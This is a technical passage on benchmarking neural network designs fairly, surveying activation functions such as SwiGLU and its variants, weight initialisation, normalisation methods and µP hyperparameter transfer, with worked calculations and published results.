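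Comparing speed by counting training steps can also mislead, because some steps take longer than others. An optimiser that needs 30% fewer steps but takes 20% longer per step saves 16% of the time, since 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84. If each step takes 50% longer, training takes 5% longer overall. Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of representing words in a text classifier and found that the best one depended on the time available. The simplest was best when less than two hours was available, a pretrained language model with fixed weights was best between about six hours and a day, and adjusting that model's weights as well was best at ten days.

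The point at which training stops can also change which design looks better. Suppose that after t thousand steps one design has a loss of 3.2 + 1/t and another has 3.1 + 3/t. At 10,000 steps the first has the lower loss, 3.30 against 3.40. They are level at 20,000 steps, and by 100,000 the second is lower, 3.13 against 3.21. Teja S and colleagues objected to fixing the number of passes through the data for this reason, and instead stopped each run when its validation loss levelled off or it reached a set maximum. Some designs also fail after a good start. In Zhao and colleagues' runs with 3 billion weights, planned for 44,000 steps, three designs broke down, one of them only at step 18,300, so a trial of 10,000 steps would not have revealed its failure.

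### Old methods that caught up

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers in several fields tuned older methods as carefully as new ones and found that much of the reported progress disappeared.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared three networks used for language before Transformers. The standard one was the LSTM, invented in 1997. Two newer designs had better reported results than the LSTM. These were the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which a search program had found. Melis and colleagues tuned all three with an automatic tool, which in one case ran about 1,500 trials. This table gives the perplexity on a standard test, the Penn Treebank. Perplexity is the number of equally likely words that would leave the model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better.

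| Design | Earlier published result | After tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million weights) | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

When tuned networks of 24 million weights each were compared, the LSTM moved from last place to first. Melis and colleagues judged that a gap of 1.0 was safely larger than the noise, so the LSTM's lead over NAS was probably real, though small. They could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM, but thought it more likely that the inventors of the RHN had already tuned their design more heavily. On a third data set, which the networks read one character at a time, the three designs were almost level.

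In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) did the same for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They gave seven variants the same architecture, tried 100 random settings of each on four sets of images, and then trained the best setting of each with 50 seeds. No variant was consistently better than one from the original GAN paper, and a weak variant could beat a strong one if it was tuned much more. They concluded that most variants could reach similar scores with enough tuning, but their table shows some large differences. On photographs of faces, WGAN-GP had an error score of 30 and the original variant had 55, a gap far larger than the variation between seeds. On handwritten digits, WGAN-GP was the worst of the seven. The results therefore support the claim that no variant was best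 everywhere more strongly than the claim that all were equal.

In metric learning, where a network learns to place similar images close together, papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found the gains "marginal at best". Some papers had changed more than the method they were testing. One widely cited 2017 paper used a newer network than its competitors. Before any training on the task, that network scored 43.5% on a set of car photographs, compared with 33.9% for its competitors' network. The code for a 2019 paper froze some of the network's weights, which the paper did not mention and which its authors said added 2 points on one data set. Most papers also checked accuracy on the test set during training and reported the highest value, another case of taking the best of many results.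 When Musgrave and colleagues used the same network for every method and tuned each one without looking at the test set, most performed about equally well.

### One recipe or several

Training every design with the same recipe can be unfair, because a recipe that suits one design can make another fail, as AdamW's learning rate did with Lion. Even for a single design, the best hyperparameters can change with the data. Melis and colleagues found that an LSTM with hyperparameters tuned for the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on a second collection of text. Retuning lowered it to 65.9, an improvement more than twice as large as the LSTM's lead over NAS on that collection.

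Zhao and colleagues trained every design with the same recipe and fixed optimiser settings. They argue that tuning each design separately would bring back the unequal effort they wanted to remove, and they accept that a shared recipe puts designs that need a different one at a disadvantage. They suggest that tuning would have changed little, citing an earlier study in which 23 of 25 attempts to retune one unsuccessful design still did worse than the baseline. But a design needs only one good setting, so the two attempts that did not do worse matter more than the 23 that did. A test with a shared recipe shows whether someone can add a component to an existing system without further tuning, but it cannot establish that the component is worse when each design has its best settings.

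When each design is tuned separately, a fair comparison also has to define what counts as equal tuning. *DeepOBS* (2019), a set of test problems for optimisers, recommends giving every method the same computational budget, especially when some have more hyperparameters than others. An equal budget still favours methods with fewer hyperparameters. Lucic and colleagues considered this fair because those methods are also easier for users to tune.

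A person who knows one method well will also choose better search ranges for it. Teja S and colleagues wanted an optimiser's inventors to publish recommended ranges as part of the optimiser. As no such ranges existed, they ran a wide search, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result, and derived the ranges from those. This replaces personal judgement with a rule, but they derived the ranges from their own test problems, so they may suit other problems less well.

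Small models can be tuned thoroughly because each run takes little compute. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the model, the compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size, so one run with a billion weights takes as much as 1,024 runs with 34 million. Lourie and colleagues (2026) trained 1,151 post-norm and 384 pre-norm Transformers, with between 4 and 134 million weights, using roughly as much compute as five runs at a billion. Pre-norm was easier to tune and its loss improved faster with size, even though post-norm had three times as many trials. When they extrapolated to models larger than those they had tested, pre-norm stayed ahead if they assumed that both designs would eventually approach the same minimum loss, but post-norm eventually overtook it if they let the minimum differ.

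## Activation functions

Activation functions are among the easiest design choices to compare, because swapping one for another often means changing a single line of code. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) traces their early history in language models, from ReLU in the first Transformer to GELU in BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most models now use SwiGLU, and *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Some of the largest models of 2026 have modified or replaced it.

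### The main functions

Without a nonlinear activation function, a deep network can compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can. Such a layer cannot compute the distance between two numbers, |a − b|, because raising a should sometimes raise the output and sometimes lower it. Two ReLU units can compute it, because ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) = |a − b|.

| Function | Formula | x = −1 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
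|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, x)² | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| SiLU | x · σ(x) | −0.269 | 0.731 | 1.762 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | −0.159 | 0.841 | 1.954 |

GELU is x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. SiLU is x · σ(x), where σ is the logistic sigmoid. Both are close to ReLU for large inputs, but they are smooth at zero and slightly negative for negative inputs. Swish is x · σ(βx), so it equals SiLU when β is 1 and approaches ReLU as β grows.

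A gated unit replaces the first matrix of the feed-forward layer with two. One matrix, W, produces gate values and the other, V, produces plain values. The layer applies an activation function to the gate values only and then multiplies the two lists entry by entry:

SwiGLU(x) = SiLU(xW) ⊗ (xV).

The original GLU uses the sigmoid instead of SiLU, GeGLU uses GELU, and ReGLU uses ReLU. If a unit's gate value is 2 and its plain value is 3, SwiGLU outputs SiLU(2) × 3 ≈ 1.762 × 3 ≈ 5.3.

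The extra matrix can make comparisons unfair. An ordinary feed-forward layer of width 4d has 8d² weights in its two matrices. A gated layer of the same width has three matrices and 12d² weights, and might do better just because it is 50% larger. For a fair test, the gated layer's width h must satisfy 3dh = 8d², which gives h = 8d/3. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, followed this rule, cutting the width from 3,072 to 2,048 at d = 768 so that both kinds of layer had 4,718,592 weights.

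*Masked Gated Linear Unit* (Tajima, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) compares a GELU model with 113 million weights to a SwiGLU model with 141 million. The SwiGLU model had a lower perplexity, 23.7 against 25.8, but some of that improvement probably came from the extra weights. The paper mainly aims to reduce the memory traffic of gated layers. Its figure that gating doubles the reads in the first half of the layer assumes that gated and ungated layers have equal widths, which again gives the gated layer more weights.

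### The search that produced Swish

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, used a program to build formulas from simple parts, such as x², sin x, addition and taking the maximum. The program tried every formula in the small search spaces. In the larger ones, which had around 10¹² possibilities, a neural network proposed formulas and learned from their scores. Each formula's score was the validation accuracy of a small image classifier that used it as an activation function, after 10,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

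They then tried eight of the best new functions in three larger networks. One of the eight reached only 85.1% accuracy in a network where ReLU reached 93.8%, so a good score in the small classifier did not guarantee a good score in a larger network. For further tests they chose Swish, one of two functions that matched or beat ReLU in all three networks. Swish was partly a rediscovery of SiLU, which other researchers had already proposed.

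On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, each function was tried with three learning rates and the best result was kept. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised accuracy from 72.0% to 74.2% on MobileNet, a network for phones, but only from 79.2% to 79.3% on the larger Inception-v4. All the networks had been designed with ReLU, which should have favoured ReLU. In a Transformer that translated English into German, SiLU scored 28.0 on one test set and ReLU 27.8.

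The best function also seems to depend on the network. In *Optimizing Neural Networks through Activation Function Discovery and Automatic Weight Initialization*, Bingham (2023) found a function for one image classifier that also beat ReLU and Swish in a second. A new search for the second classifier found an even better one.

### Shazeer's test of gated units

Shazeer compared eight feed-forward layers in a Transformer that learned to fill in missing stretches of text. Each version had one full run of 524,288 steps and four runs of 65,536 steps to measure the noise. These are the losses on held-out text, with the standard deviation of the short runs in brackets:

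| Layer | Short runs | Full run |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 |
| SiLU | 1.994 (0.003) | 1.683 |
| GLU | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 |
| Bilinear (gated, no activation function) | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 (0.003) | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 |
| GeGLU | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 |

Every gated layer beat every ungated one in the full runs, where SwiGLU's loss was 2.4% lower than ReLU's. In the short runs, SwiGLU led ReLU by 0.053, far more than the roughly 0.009 that the formula for comparing averages requires. GELU also clearly led ReLU in the short runs, but that lead was gone by the end of the full runs. The difference between GeGLU and SwiGLU was too small to rank them.

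The gated models also did better on most of the language tasks they were then fine-tuned on. On SuperGLUE, a set of such tasks, SwiGLU averaged 74.6 and ReLU 72.8. An earlier study had measured a standard deviation of about 0.4 between runs. Shazeer fine-tuned each model only once and reported the best score from any point in that run, so these results are weaker evidence than the losses. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

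A later comparison of SiLU and GELU gates shows how easily one run can create a difference. In *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), small Transformers with either gate performed about equally on three toy tasks, except on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock). On that task, four of the five SiLU runs reached about 99.6% accuracy, but the fifth ended at 31.5% and lowered the SiLU average to 85.9%.

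### Reasons for the functions, and tests of them

The usual reason for preferring ReLU to the sigmoid is that the sigmoid can cause vanishing gradients. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, and the backward pass multiplies the slopes of successive layers. Ten sigmoid layers can therefore shrink a gradient by a factor of about a million (0.25¹⁰), ignoring the weights. ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input. *A survey on recently proposed activation functions for Deep Learning* (2022) credits the switch to ReLU with making deep networks trainable.

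This argument does not help much in choosing between modern functions. SiLU's slope is 0.5 at zero and stays below 1 until the input reaches about 1.25, yet it did at least as well as ReLU in the image networks. Ramachandran and colleagues suggested that residual connections had made ReLU's slope less important. But SiLU also beat ReLU in MobileNet and Inception-v3, which have no residual connections, so another factor, perhaps normalisation, must also have helped.

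ReLU can also produce dead units, which output zero for every example and stop learning, like those in the toy network. Leaky ReLU avoids this by outputting 0.01x for negative inputs. In the same experiments, it scored close to ReLU, with 72.5% against ReLU's 72.0% on MobileNet, 79.5% against 79.6% on Inception-ResNet-v2, and 27.9 against 27.8 in translation. Leaky ReLU should have clearly done better if dead units were a serious problem, so they do not seem to have harmed these networks much, though they can still ruin a run with a bad learning rate.

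Others attribute Swish's performance to its smooth curve or its dip below zero. Ramachandran and colleagues found that many inputs in a trained network fell in the range of the dip, but this does not show that the dip helped. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is also smooth but has no dip. It was about as accurate as Swish on Inception-ResNet-v2, but it scored 23.6 in translation, well below ReLU. Smoothness alone therefore does not ensure good performance, and ReLU did well without it.

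The exact shape of the gate may matter little if the network trains with it from the start. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) replaced SiLU in SwiGLU with a function that peaks at an input of about 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. They trained three pairs of models at each of two sizes, one model with each gate, using the same starting weights and data order within a pair. Loss with the new gate was 0.11% lower at 9 million weights and 0.12% higher at 30 million. Both sizes are tiny, and the smaller models had learned little, since their loss of 5.7 is equivalent to choosing uniformly among about 300 tokens.

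Removing the gate's response to large positive inputs from a trained 30-million-weight SwiGLU model raised its loss by 0.96, a severe failure. The trained network depended on a part of the function that another network could do without. An ablation on a trained model can therefore make a component seem much more important for training than it is.

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for gating based on training speed. It uses a simplified theory of very wide networks, in which the error splits into independent parts. Each training step multiplies part i by 1 − ηλᵢ, where η is the learning rate and λᵢ depends on the network and the data. The largest λ limits the learning rate, and the part with the smallest λ takes longest to remove. The ratio of the largest λ to the smallest is the condition number. With a learning rate of one over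 the largest λ, cutting the slowest part to 1% of its initial size takes about 460 steps if the condition number is 100 and about 44 if it is 10.

They proved that, for random inputs and two-layer networks, the condition number grows in proportion to n/d with ReLU and n/d² with ReGLU, where n is the number of examples and d the number of inputs. The theory predicts that ReLU learns faster at first and ReGLU then overtakes it, which they also saw in small experiments. Gating also lowered the condition number in GPT-2 and an image Transformer. Gated and ungated models with the same training loss had about the same gap between training and validation loss, so gating seems to speed up learning rather than improve generalisation. These results don't prove that the condition number causes the gains in large language models, but this explanation is more testable than Shazeer's.

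### SwiGLU against squared ReLU

Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models use squared ReLU, without a gate. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, compared it with SwiGLU in nGPT, a design that keeps the vectors in the weight matrices and the running vector for each token at length 1. They matched the number of weights and trained mixture-of-experts models of six sizes:

| Total weights | Training tokens | SwiGLU's lead in training loss | Lead in validation loss |
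|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 0.42% | 0.38% |
| 2 billion | 140 billion | 0.63% | 0.64% |
| 4 billion | 215 billion | 0.50% | 0.49% |
| 7 billion | 310 billion | 0.69% | 0.65% |
| 14 billion | 560 billion | 0.92% | 0.94% |
| 30 billion | 1 trillion | 0.99% | 0.82% |

The largest model took roughly 175 times as much compute as the smallest, and SwiGLU's lead in training loss more than doubled over that range. The table has one result per size and no measure of noise, so the individual gaps are uncertain. But if the functions were equally good, SwiGLU would have only a 1 in 64 chance of leading at all six sizes. It is less certain that the lead grows than that it exists, especially as the validation gap shrank at the largest size.

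A 1% lead in loss is equivalent to about 20% more compute, because loss in these experiments fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.054. SwiGLU was up to 5% slower to run, so Loshchilov and Ginsburg put its net advantage at 15–20% and recommend it as nGPT's default. The lead could be different in an ordinary Transformer, since nGPT also rescales the values inside the feed-forward layer.

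### When SwiGLU's outputs grow too large

SwiGLU multiplies two values that both depend on the input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. If the gate and plain values in the earlier example double to 4 and 6, the output rises from 5.3 to 23.6. Extreme values are a particular problem when training uses 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. These numbers cover a limited range, and rescaling a group of values to fit an outlier reduces the precision of the rest.

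Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, proposed a gate that grows more slowly. For a positive gate value g, it replaces SiLU(g) with

g^(3/(√g + 1)) · σ(g).

PowLU and SwiGLU both output 15.7 when the gate and plain values are each 4, but when each value is 100, SwiGLU outputs 10,000 and PowLU about 350.

The reason to use PowLU instead of SwiGLU is that it makes training more stable. In one 8-bit run with SwiGLU, the loss began to spike after about 76,200 steps. A version of SwiGLU that cut off large values delayed the spikes, and PowLU avoided them. PowLU did not improve the loss. In a small test, it ended at 1.912 and SwiGLU at 1.910, and their scaling curves were nearly identical. In a model with 124 billion weights, PowLU scored higher on 12 of 17 benchmarks, mostly by small margins.

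Jiang and colleagues switched to the other functions partway through a run that had started with SwiGLU, so the experiment did not test how stable those functions are from the start of training. SwiGLU was stable in 16-bit training and reached a lower loss. The spikes came from combining SwiGLU with low precision, and changing either one could prevent them.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model that keeps SwiGLU but clips its activations. A few experts produced huge outputs even though their gate and plain vectors were of normal size. This can happen when the two vectors' largest entries line up. Multiplied entry by entry, (10, 0) and (10, 0) give (100, 0), but (10, 0) and (0, 10) give (0, 0). The developers preferred clipping the activations to clipping the weights because it acts directly on the problem and rarely changes normal values. They also warn that gated units are prone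 to exploding values when Muon is the optimiser.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 used SwiGLU, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026), but the model card for *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion weights, lists SiTU-GLU. SiTU-GLU passes values through b · tanh(x/b), which leaves small values almost unchanged and never exceeds b. Since b is 4 on the gate side and 25 on the plain side, no output can exceed 100. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that activations had started to grow uncontrollably across the long chain of matrix multiplications in K3's expert layers.

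*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) directly compares SiTU-GLU and SwiGLU in models with 393 million weights, with one run each. SiTU-GLU did not improve quality. This result does not count against Moonshot AI's reason for using SiTU-GLU, because a model that small may never have the problem SiTU-GLU is meant to solve.

### Weighing loss against cost

A new function also takes engineering work. When LMSYS (2026) added K3 to SGLang, its software for running models, it reported that none of the existing fast code for expert layers worked unchanged, partly because of SiTU. The gate that Ge and colleagues tested also had no optimised code, and it made training 10% slower and used 19% more memory.

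These drawbacks can easily outweigh the gain from a better gate. Most measured differences between gated units that train normally are 0.1–0.2% of the loss. By the nGPT scaling rule, that is equivalent to only about 2–4% of compute, less than the slowdown from unoptimised code. Replacing an ungated function with a gated one has a larger effect, 0.4–2.4% in the comparisons of SwiGLU with squared ReLU and ReLU, and can justify a small slowdown. In very large or low-precision training, a function that prevents a failed run can be the better choice even if its loss is slightly higher.

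## Initialisation and normalisation

The activation function also affects how large the initial weights should be. If the weights are too small, the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers, and if they are too large, it explodes. For a simple network, a short calculation gives the right size before training starts.

### Deriving the size of the starting weights

Each unit in a layer with n inputs computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose the weights are independent random draws from a distribution that is symmetric around zero and has variance v. Squaring y gives n terms such as w₁²x₁², plus cross terms such as 2w₁w₂x₁x₂. The cross terms average to zero because the weights do. With E[ ] standing for the average, that leaves

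E[y²] = n · v · E[x²].

Without an activation function, the mean square stays the same from layer to layer if v = 1/n. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which removes half of the mean square on average because y is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each layer then multiplies the mean square by nv/2, so keeping it constant requires v = 2/n.

The difference between v = 1/n and v = 2/n compounds with each layer. After 50 ReLU layers with v = 1/n, the mean square has shrunk by a factor of 2⁵⁰, which makes a typical value about 34 million times smaller. With v = 2/n the mean square is unchanged, and with v = 3/n it grows by a factor of about 640 million.

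The same argument applies to gradients, which pass backward through the same weights, but with the number of outputs replacing the number of inputs. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) derived both conditions for activation functions that are nearly linear around zero, such as tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. The forward pass requires v = 1/n_in and the backward pass requires v = 1/n_out. They proposed the compromise v = 2/(n_in + n_out).

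The usual method at the time drew weights uniformly from between −1/√n and 1/√n. This gives a variance of 1/(3n), so each layer cuts the mean square to a third. Glorot and Bengio compared this method with their own on tanh networks with five hidden layers, tuning the learning rate for each. Their rule lowered the error from 27.2% to 15.6% on pictures of simple shapes, but only from 1.76% to 1.64% on handwritten digits. Both rules are still in use. The PyTorch default of ±0.022 mentioned earlier is ±1/√2048, from the older method, and the Keras default of ±0.048 comes from Glorot and Bengio's formula.

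He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, added the factor of two for ReLU and tested it against the rule for linear layers on ImageNet. With 14 layers, the two rules gave almost the same error, 33.8% and 33.9%. With 22 layers, both networks trained, but the one with the ReLU rule started improving sooner. With 30 layers, only the network with the ReLU rule trained. By their calculation, the linear rule makes the signal about 2,000 times too small after 22 layers and 33,000 times too small after 30. Since the 22-layer network still trained with the linear rule, training can tolerate a signal that is much too small. The 30-layer network with the ReLU rule had an error of 38.6%, which was worse than the 14-layer network's.

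The same method gives a rule for other activation functions:

| Activation function | Share of the mean square it keeps | Weight variance that keeps the signal constant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/n |
| ReLU | 0.5 | 2/n |
| Leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.25 for negative inputs | 0.531 | 1.88/n |
| GELU, for inputs with a variance of 1 | 0.425 | 2.35/n |

No single initialisation constant is right for GELU, because the share of the mean square it keeps falls towards 0.25 as its inputs get smaller. Under the ReLU rule, a GELU network loses 15% of the mean square in the first GELU layer and up to half per layer in later ones. Bingham's AutoInit method estimates the mean and variance of the signal through each type of layer and sets the weights accordingly.

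### How residual connections changed the problem

A residual connection adds a block's output F(x) to its input x. If the block's weights follow the rules above, F(x) has about the same mean square as x, and the sum's is about twice as large. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, point out that the signal therefore grows exponentially with depth. After 50 blocks its mean square is about 2⁵⁰ times that of the input, so rules that keep the signal stable in a plain network fail to do so in a residual one.

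Normalisation controls this growth by measuring the values during training and rescaling them. The main types use variants of one formula:

output = γ × (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β,

where ε is a tiny constant and the network learns γ and β. Batch normalisation, from 2015, takes the mean and variance of one feature over all the examples in a batch. An example's output then depends on which other examples are in the batch, and training can become unstable when batches are small. Layer normalisation uses all the features of a single token instead. It turns the vector (2, 4, 4, 6) into about (−1.41, 0, 0, 1.41), before γ and β. RMS normalisation leaves out the mean and only divides by the root mean square, which gives (0.47, 0.94, 0.94, 1.41). It takes less computation, and LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models use it.

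Normalisation also changes the effect of the initial weight scale. When it directly follows a layer, doubling that layer's weights has almost no effect on the output but halves their gradients. Plain gradient descent then takes steps half as long on weights twice as large, so the relative change is a quarter of what it was. The initial scale therefore works like a second learning rate. Researchers still disagree about why batch normalisation helps training so much.

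### Before or after the sublayer

The original Transformer used post-norm, which replaces x with LN(x + F(x)), where LN is layer normalisation and F is attention or the feed-forward layer. Pre-norm replaces x with x + F(LN(x)) and adds one more normalisation at the end of the network.

In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), Xiong, Yang and colleagues analysed pre-norm and post-norm networks at the start of training. In a pre-norm network, every part receives an input of standard size and adds a similar amount to the running vector, so the vector's mean square grows in proportion to depth, not exponentially. The final normalisation divides by the size of this vector, which also shrinks the gradients. For the last feed-forward layer of a network with L layers, their upper bound on the gradient is smaller by a factor of √L with pre-norm than with post-norm. The gradient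 they measured for this layer stayed at about 1.6 in post-norm networks of different depths and fell with depth in pre-norm networks.

Large gradients near the output make a high learning rate dangerous in the first steps, which would explain why post-norm Transformers need a warm-up. On a German–English translation task, a post-norm model scored about 34 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) with a warm-up of 4,000 steps and 8.45 without one. With a warm-up of 500 steps, it scored 31.2 at one learning rate and 2.8 at double that rate. A pre-norm model reached about 34 with no warm-up.

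The explanation is less certain than the result. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes later work in which researchers doubted that large gradients were the direct cause. In their account, a post-norm network depends more on the outputs of F, so a small change to the weights shifts its final output further. Pre-norm networks can also still need warm-up. Xiong and colleagues trained their pre-norm translation models at learning rates of 0.0015 or less, but the small language model that Wen and colleagues trained at 0.008 failed when they shortened its warm-up.

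### Training without normalisation

Zhang and colleagues investigated whether a better initialisation could replace normalisation. Dividing each sum x + F(x) by √2 keeps the signal constant, but this did not work in networks of more than 100 layers at the learning rate that suited batch normalisation. It failed because each training step changes all the blocks at once, and their changes push the output in similar directions. In a network with L blocks, each block should therefore contribute only about 1/L of the total change.

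Their method, Fixup, therefore starts the last layer of each block at zero, so that the block contributes nothing at first. It multiplies the block's other starting weights by L^(−1/(2m−2)), where L is the number of blocks and m is the number of layers in each. For 50 blocks of two layers, the multiplier is 0.14. Fixup also adds a few learned constants. After one pass through the data, a 10,000-layer network trained this way was as accurate as one with batch normalisation.

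Fixup made training stable but did not always match the accuracy of normalisation. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network had an error of 27.6% with Fixup and 23.6% with batch normalisation, even though Fixup fitted the training images better. Adding Mixup, which blends training images to reduce overfitting, brought the errors to 24.0% and 23.3%. Batch normalisation evidently limited overfitting as well as stabilising training. In translation, Fixup matched or slightly beat layer normalisation.

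Fixup did much worse on a later architecture. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, tried it on an image Transformer, where it reached 77.2% accuracy and layer normalisation 82.3%, after a learning-rate search for each. Their own replacement, Dynamic Tanh (DyT), computes

γ × tanh(αx) + β,

where α is a single learned number. They had noticed that layer normalisation in trained Transformers acts much like an S-shaped curve, leaving about 99% of values in a nearly straight section and squashing the extremes. The squashing is essential. When they removed tanh and kept α, training diverged.

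They trained LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion weights on 200 billion tokens each. At every size, DyT's training loss was within 0.01 of RMS normalisation's, and its average score on 15 tasks was the same. But the language models needed a carefully chosen starting value for α, so removing normalisation meant that initialisation had to be tuned again. At a width of 1,024 the best value was 1.0 throughout the network, while at 8,192 it was 0.2 in attention blocks and 0.05 elsewhere. DyT also worked poorly as a replacement for batch normalisation in older image networks.

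In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for a better curve and chose Derf, which uses erf(αx + s), a rescaled version of the normal distribution's cumulative curve with a learned shift s. It reached 82.8% on the same kind of image Transformer. That figure probably overstates Derf's performance a little, because they chose it from many candidates using the same model and data. The gains on DNA and speech are better evidence because the search didn't use those tasks. Accuracy rose by 0.4–0.5 points on DNA, and the loss on speech fell by 0.02.

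Derf only matched layer normalisation on a small GPT-2, with a validation loss of 2.94 for both. In all ten models tested, training loss was higher with Derf than with normalisation, so its advantage came from generalising better. That advantage may be small in a large language model that sees most of its text only once and has less opportunity to overfit.

*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMS normalisation under a simplifying assumption. A related derivation gives a curve based on x/√(x² + 1), which treats outliers more like normalisation does. This closer imitation did not produce a better replacement in Chen and colleagues' search, where that type of curve scored 82.3%, no better than layer normalisation and below Derf.

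These experiments replaced every normalisation layer, including the last. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) treats the last one separately, because it also fixes the scale of the network's output.

### Carrying settings over to a wider network

Large models cost too much to tune directly. Maximal update parametrisation (µP), introduced in 2021, is a set of rules for adjusting the initial scale of the weights and the learning rate with width, so that settings found on a narrow model also suit a wide one. As *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the idea is to choose a learning rate at which one step changes each layer's values by an amount that does not depend on the width.

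Starting weights and updates need different scaling rules because their contributions to a unit's sum grow at different rates with the number of inputs, n. The starting weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the total grows only with √n. Training moves each weight in a direction that depends on its input, so the changes mostly reinforce one another and their total grows with n. Adam's steps are roughly as large as the learning rate, so the learning rate has to fall in proportion to 1/n.

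Suppose someone finds that a learning rate of 0.01 works best at a width of 256 and wants to train a network 16 times as wide. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives the exponents, which lead to these settings:

| Setting | Changes with width as | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of starting weights, hidden layers | 1/√n | 0.0625 | 0.0156 |
| Standard deviation of starting weights, output layer | 1/n | 0.0039 | 0.00024 |
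| Adam's learning rate, hidden layers | 1/n | 0.01 | 0.000625 |

At the old rate of 0.01, each step would change the hidden values of the wider network about 16 times too much. The output weights start smaller than the hidden ones because training soon aligns the hidden values with them, and the products of the two then add up too. The layer that turns tokens into vectors keeps its learning rate, since widening the network does not give it more inputs. The rules also depend on the optimiser, and with plain gradient descent µP does not change the learning rate.

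Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, used µP to tune three optimisers. For each combination of optimiser and architecture, they tried 365 settings on models with 50 million weights and 1 billion tokens, then used the best on models with 2.7 billion weights and 60 billion tokens. If compute is proportional to weights times tokens, the 365 trials for one combination took about 11% as much compute as one large run. In separate tests of the optimisers Lion and Sophia, the best learning rate stayed the same at widths from 128 to 2,048, but results were sensitive to small departures from it, especially with Lion. A search at full size would have taken more compute than they had, so nobody knows how close the transferred settings were to the best ones there.

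### Where the transfer fails

The rule assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs. If they line up only partly, the total change grows more slowly than n, and dividing the learning rate by n reduces it more than necessary. If the change grew as n^0.75, the learning rate for a network 16 times as wide would need to be divided by 8 rather than 16. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) cites a large 2024 study that questioned this assumption and arrived at different rules that worked at least as well.

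Long training runs are another difficulty. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), recent research suggests that the transfer works mainly early in training and that extending it requires changes to weight decay. One reason is that AdamW usually shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight-decay setting, so cutting the learning rate 16-fold also weakens the decay 16-fold unless someone raises that setting. The effect is small over a hundred steps but can become large over a hundred thousand.

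µP was designed for changes in width, and depth needs a further rule. CompleteP (2025) extends µP by dividing the output of each residual block by the number of layers. The reasoning resembles Fixup's, since more blocks mean more changes that add up. But *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* notes that researchers disagree about whether settings carry over to deeper networks. It also found that the learning rate did not transfer in nGPT, the design that keeps its vectors at length 1, until a modified version called νGPT added scaling rules. Keeping every vector the same length was therefore not enough.

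The µP rules also failed in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which applies them to networks for particle physics. Training became clearly unstable when the researchers transferred the learning rate to large networks. They did not try to transfer the settings that limit overfitting, because µP generally does not cover them. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) lists proofs of hyperparameter transfer for restricted cases, such as networks without activation functions, and describes the general case as an open question.

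### How much the starting point still matters

A moderately wrong starting scale for the weights rarely prevents a modern Transformer with normalisation and residual connections from training. Schlotthauer and colleagues fixed the scale at a value that had worked in earlier experiments and used their tuning trials for the learning rate and a multiplier for the last layer. The starting scale still needs care in networks without normalisation, in very deep networks, and when someone wants to reuse a learning rate at a different width.

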